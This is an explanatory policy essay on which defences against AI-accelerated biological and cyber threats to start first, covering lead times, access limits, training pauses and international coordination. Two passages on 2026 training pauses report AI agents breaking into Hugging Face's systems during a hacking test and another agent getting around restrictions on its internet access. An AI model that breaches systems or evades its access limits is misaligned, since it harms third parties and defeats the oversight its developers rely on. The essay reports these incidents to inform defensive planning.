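Planners need a deadline to know which defences to start first. In the Active Site trial, about 5% of beginners with AI completed the core laboratory tasks. Suppose a new model raises that share to 25% in January 2029, while beginners without AI stay at 5%. In that case, the forecasters surveyed after the trial would more than triple their estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak. The table counts back from January 2029, using assumed lead times.

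| Defence | What to fund | What to permit or restrict | Lead time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Tests of suppliers' screening systems | Ban sales without screening | 2 years | January 2027 |
| Respirators | 20 million reusable masks | Nothing new | 20 months | May 2027 |
| Early detection | Regular sampling and sequencing | Let laboratories share data | 18 months | July 2027 |
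| General-purpose vaccine technology | Trials against known viruses | Let regulators reuse earlier safety data for new versions | 3½ years | July 2025 |
| Limits on AI access | Tests for dangerous abilities | Withhold those abilities from the public | 6 months | July 2028 |

The White House policy of November 2026 covers only researchers with federal funding, so screening every buyer would require a new law. If Congress took a year to pass it and suppliers took another year to comply, lawmakers would have to start almost immediately.

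The most useful spending on early detection may be on data. *16 Concrete, Ambitious AI Project Proposals for Science and Security* (alejoacelas, 2025) includes a proposal by Simon Grimm to generate the data that AI needs to recognise new outbreaks through metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample. Laboratories would probably need to collect samples for at least a year to learn which changes are seasonal, and more intelligence would not shorten that time.

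Making the respirators would take 20 months at a million a month and cost $600 million at an assumed $30 each. They wouldn't need to stop every infection. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and better ventilation halves that number to 1.5, the outbreak still grows. If 60% of infected people also take precautions that prevent 80% of the infections they would otherwise cause, each case leads to about 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak shrinks.

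The vaccine technology would not be ready by the deadline. Animal tests and the first two trial phases take three and a half years on the ordinary timetable used earlier, so testing that started in January 2027 would end in mid-2030. Limiting access to the AI could cover part of the gap. The Institute for Progress uses "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first evidence of a new ability and its wide availability. If the developer withheld the ability and competitors took 11 months to match it, the buffer would last until December 2029. The vaccines would still arrive about seven months late, and until then governments would have to rely on the other defences.

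### What if AI speeds everything up at once?

The same model that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help an engineer plan a drone factory and a salesman write to customers. General improvements in AI could therefore make all five technologies arrive sooner without changing their order.

Speeding up all research equally can reverse the order in which technologies arrive. In an invented example, a weapon takes eleven years of research and half a year of physical work, while the defence against it takes eight years of research and two years of trials. At today's pace, the defence arrives a year and a half before the weapon. If AI makes the research ten times as fast but doesn't shorten the physical work or the trials, the weapon takes 1.6 years and the defence takes 2.8, so the weapon arrives more than a year before the defence.

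This suggests doing the slow physical work now and leaving much of the thinking until AI makes it easier. Planners can recruit volunteers, build factories and pass laws before they have the best vaccine design. One example of work that can wait, from the Institute for Progress, is proving mathematically that the software in power grids and hospitals is secure. This would be extremely expensive today but may become affordable as AI gets better at programming.

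Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that markets may erase the gains from such efforts. Companies would soon have built any profitable tool anyway, and a new model can make an old one obsolete. Forethought replies that funders can choose tools that markets neglect, and that even a temporary lead is valuable at a crucial time. It also favours work that AI will automate slowly, including experiments whose pace is set by biological processes.

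Dual-use research is harder to deal with because scientists who want to detect dangerous viruses need to know what makes them dangerous, and weapon makers could use the same knowledge. But respirators, ventilation and customer checks have almost no use in an attack, so funders can speed them up with little risk. In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers need much the same skill at finding weaknesses in software, so the order depends more on who gets to use a method first than on who invents it.

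### Access limits and training pauses in 2026

OpenAI tried to give defenders that head start in September 2026. It classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities and said only a small group of testers would get full access to those capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This gives the testers time to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have a comparable tool.

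Limiting access to a model may not give defenders much time. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that most assessments expect China to develop similar models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already. A year is enough to repair a good deal of important software, but developing a vaccine normally takes much longer. Access limits also don't control what a model does inside the company that developed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

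After that attack, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the deployment-focused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

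These pauses show that a developer can stop some of its most valuable work within days, but not that developers can slow the whole sequence. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for two weeks loses only about an eighth of a doubling. OpenAI's competitors also kept working. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but by November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

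A longer pause by every leading developer could change the order as well as the dates, because clinical trials and mask factories would keep running during it. In the invented example of the weapon and its defence, a 15-month pause would be enough for the defence to arrive first if research on the weapon stopped and the trials continued. In practice, the weapon's makers could keep working with the models they already had.

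### Would rivals cooperate?

Buterin doubts that a worldwide slowdown can last, because whoever cheats gets ahead. But he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. Bostrom thought bans were more feasible when a technology requires rare materials and large facilities, as nuclear weapons do. Training the most capable AI requires large data centres, which governments can also find and inspect. A finished model is much easier to hide, because a thief can copy it onto ordinary storage drives. An agreement to limit training would therefore be easier to enforce than one to limit the use of existing models.

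Forethought's main reply is that speeding up a defence doesn't require a rival's consent. If one country stockpiles respirators, its people are safer whatever other countries do. Some defences also protect the rival, which gives both sides a reason to share them. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that secure AI systems could make agreements easier to monitor, because each side could submit sensitive information to an AI intermediary without showing it to the other. Both sides would first have to trust the AI, and neither is likely to accept one that the other built.

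### Which order is safer?

Even someone who could choose the order might choose badly. In 2002 Bostrom thought superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help design defences against dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. More recently, Forethought has called a path on which superintelligence arrives before most other AI-driven changes "unusually perilous". It would prefer people to have better tools for reasoning and coordination first.

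Bostrom and Forethought both ask which technology would make the next one safer. They reach different answers partly because they compare superintelligence with different alternatives, and partly because Forethought is less willing to assume humans would control superintelligence. Nobody has tested either judgement, and a government that acted on the wrong one could spend years making the danger arrive sooner.

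Planners can reduce this risk by preferring measures that would be worthwhile in almost any order. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, takes this approach after assessing an open letter in which AI company employees called on governments to "pace" frontier development. Respirators stockpiled against bioweapons would also help in a natural pandemic, and faster clinical trials would bring patients better drugs even if research-capable AI arrived decades late. Delaying automated companies so that medicines could come first is a much bigger gamble, because if those companies would have paid for the trials, the medicines would be delayed too.
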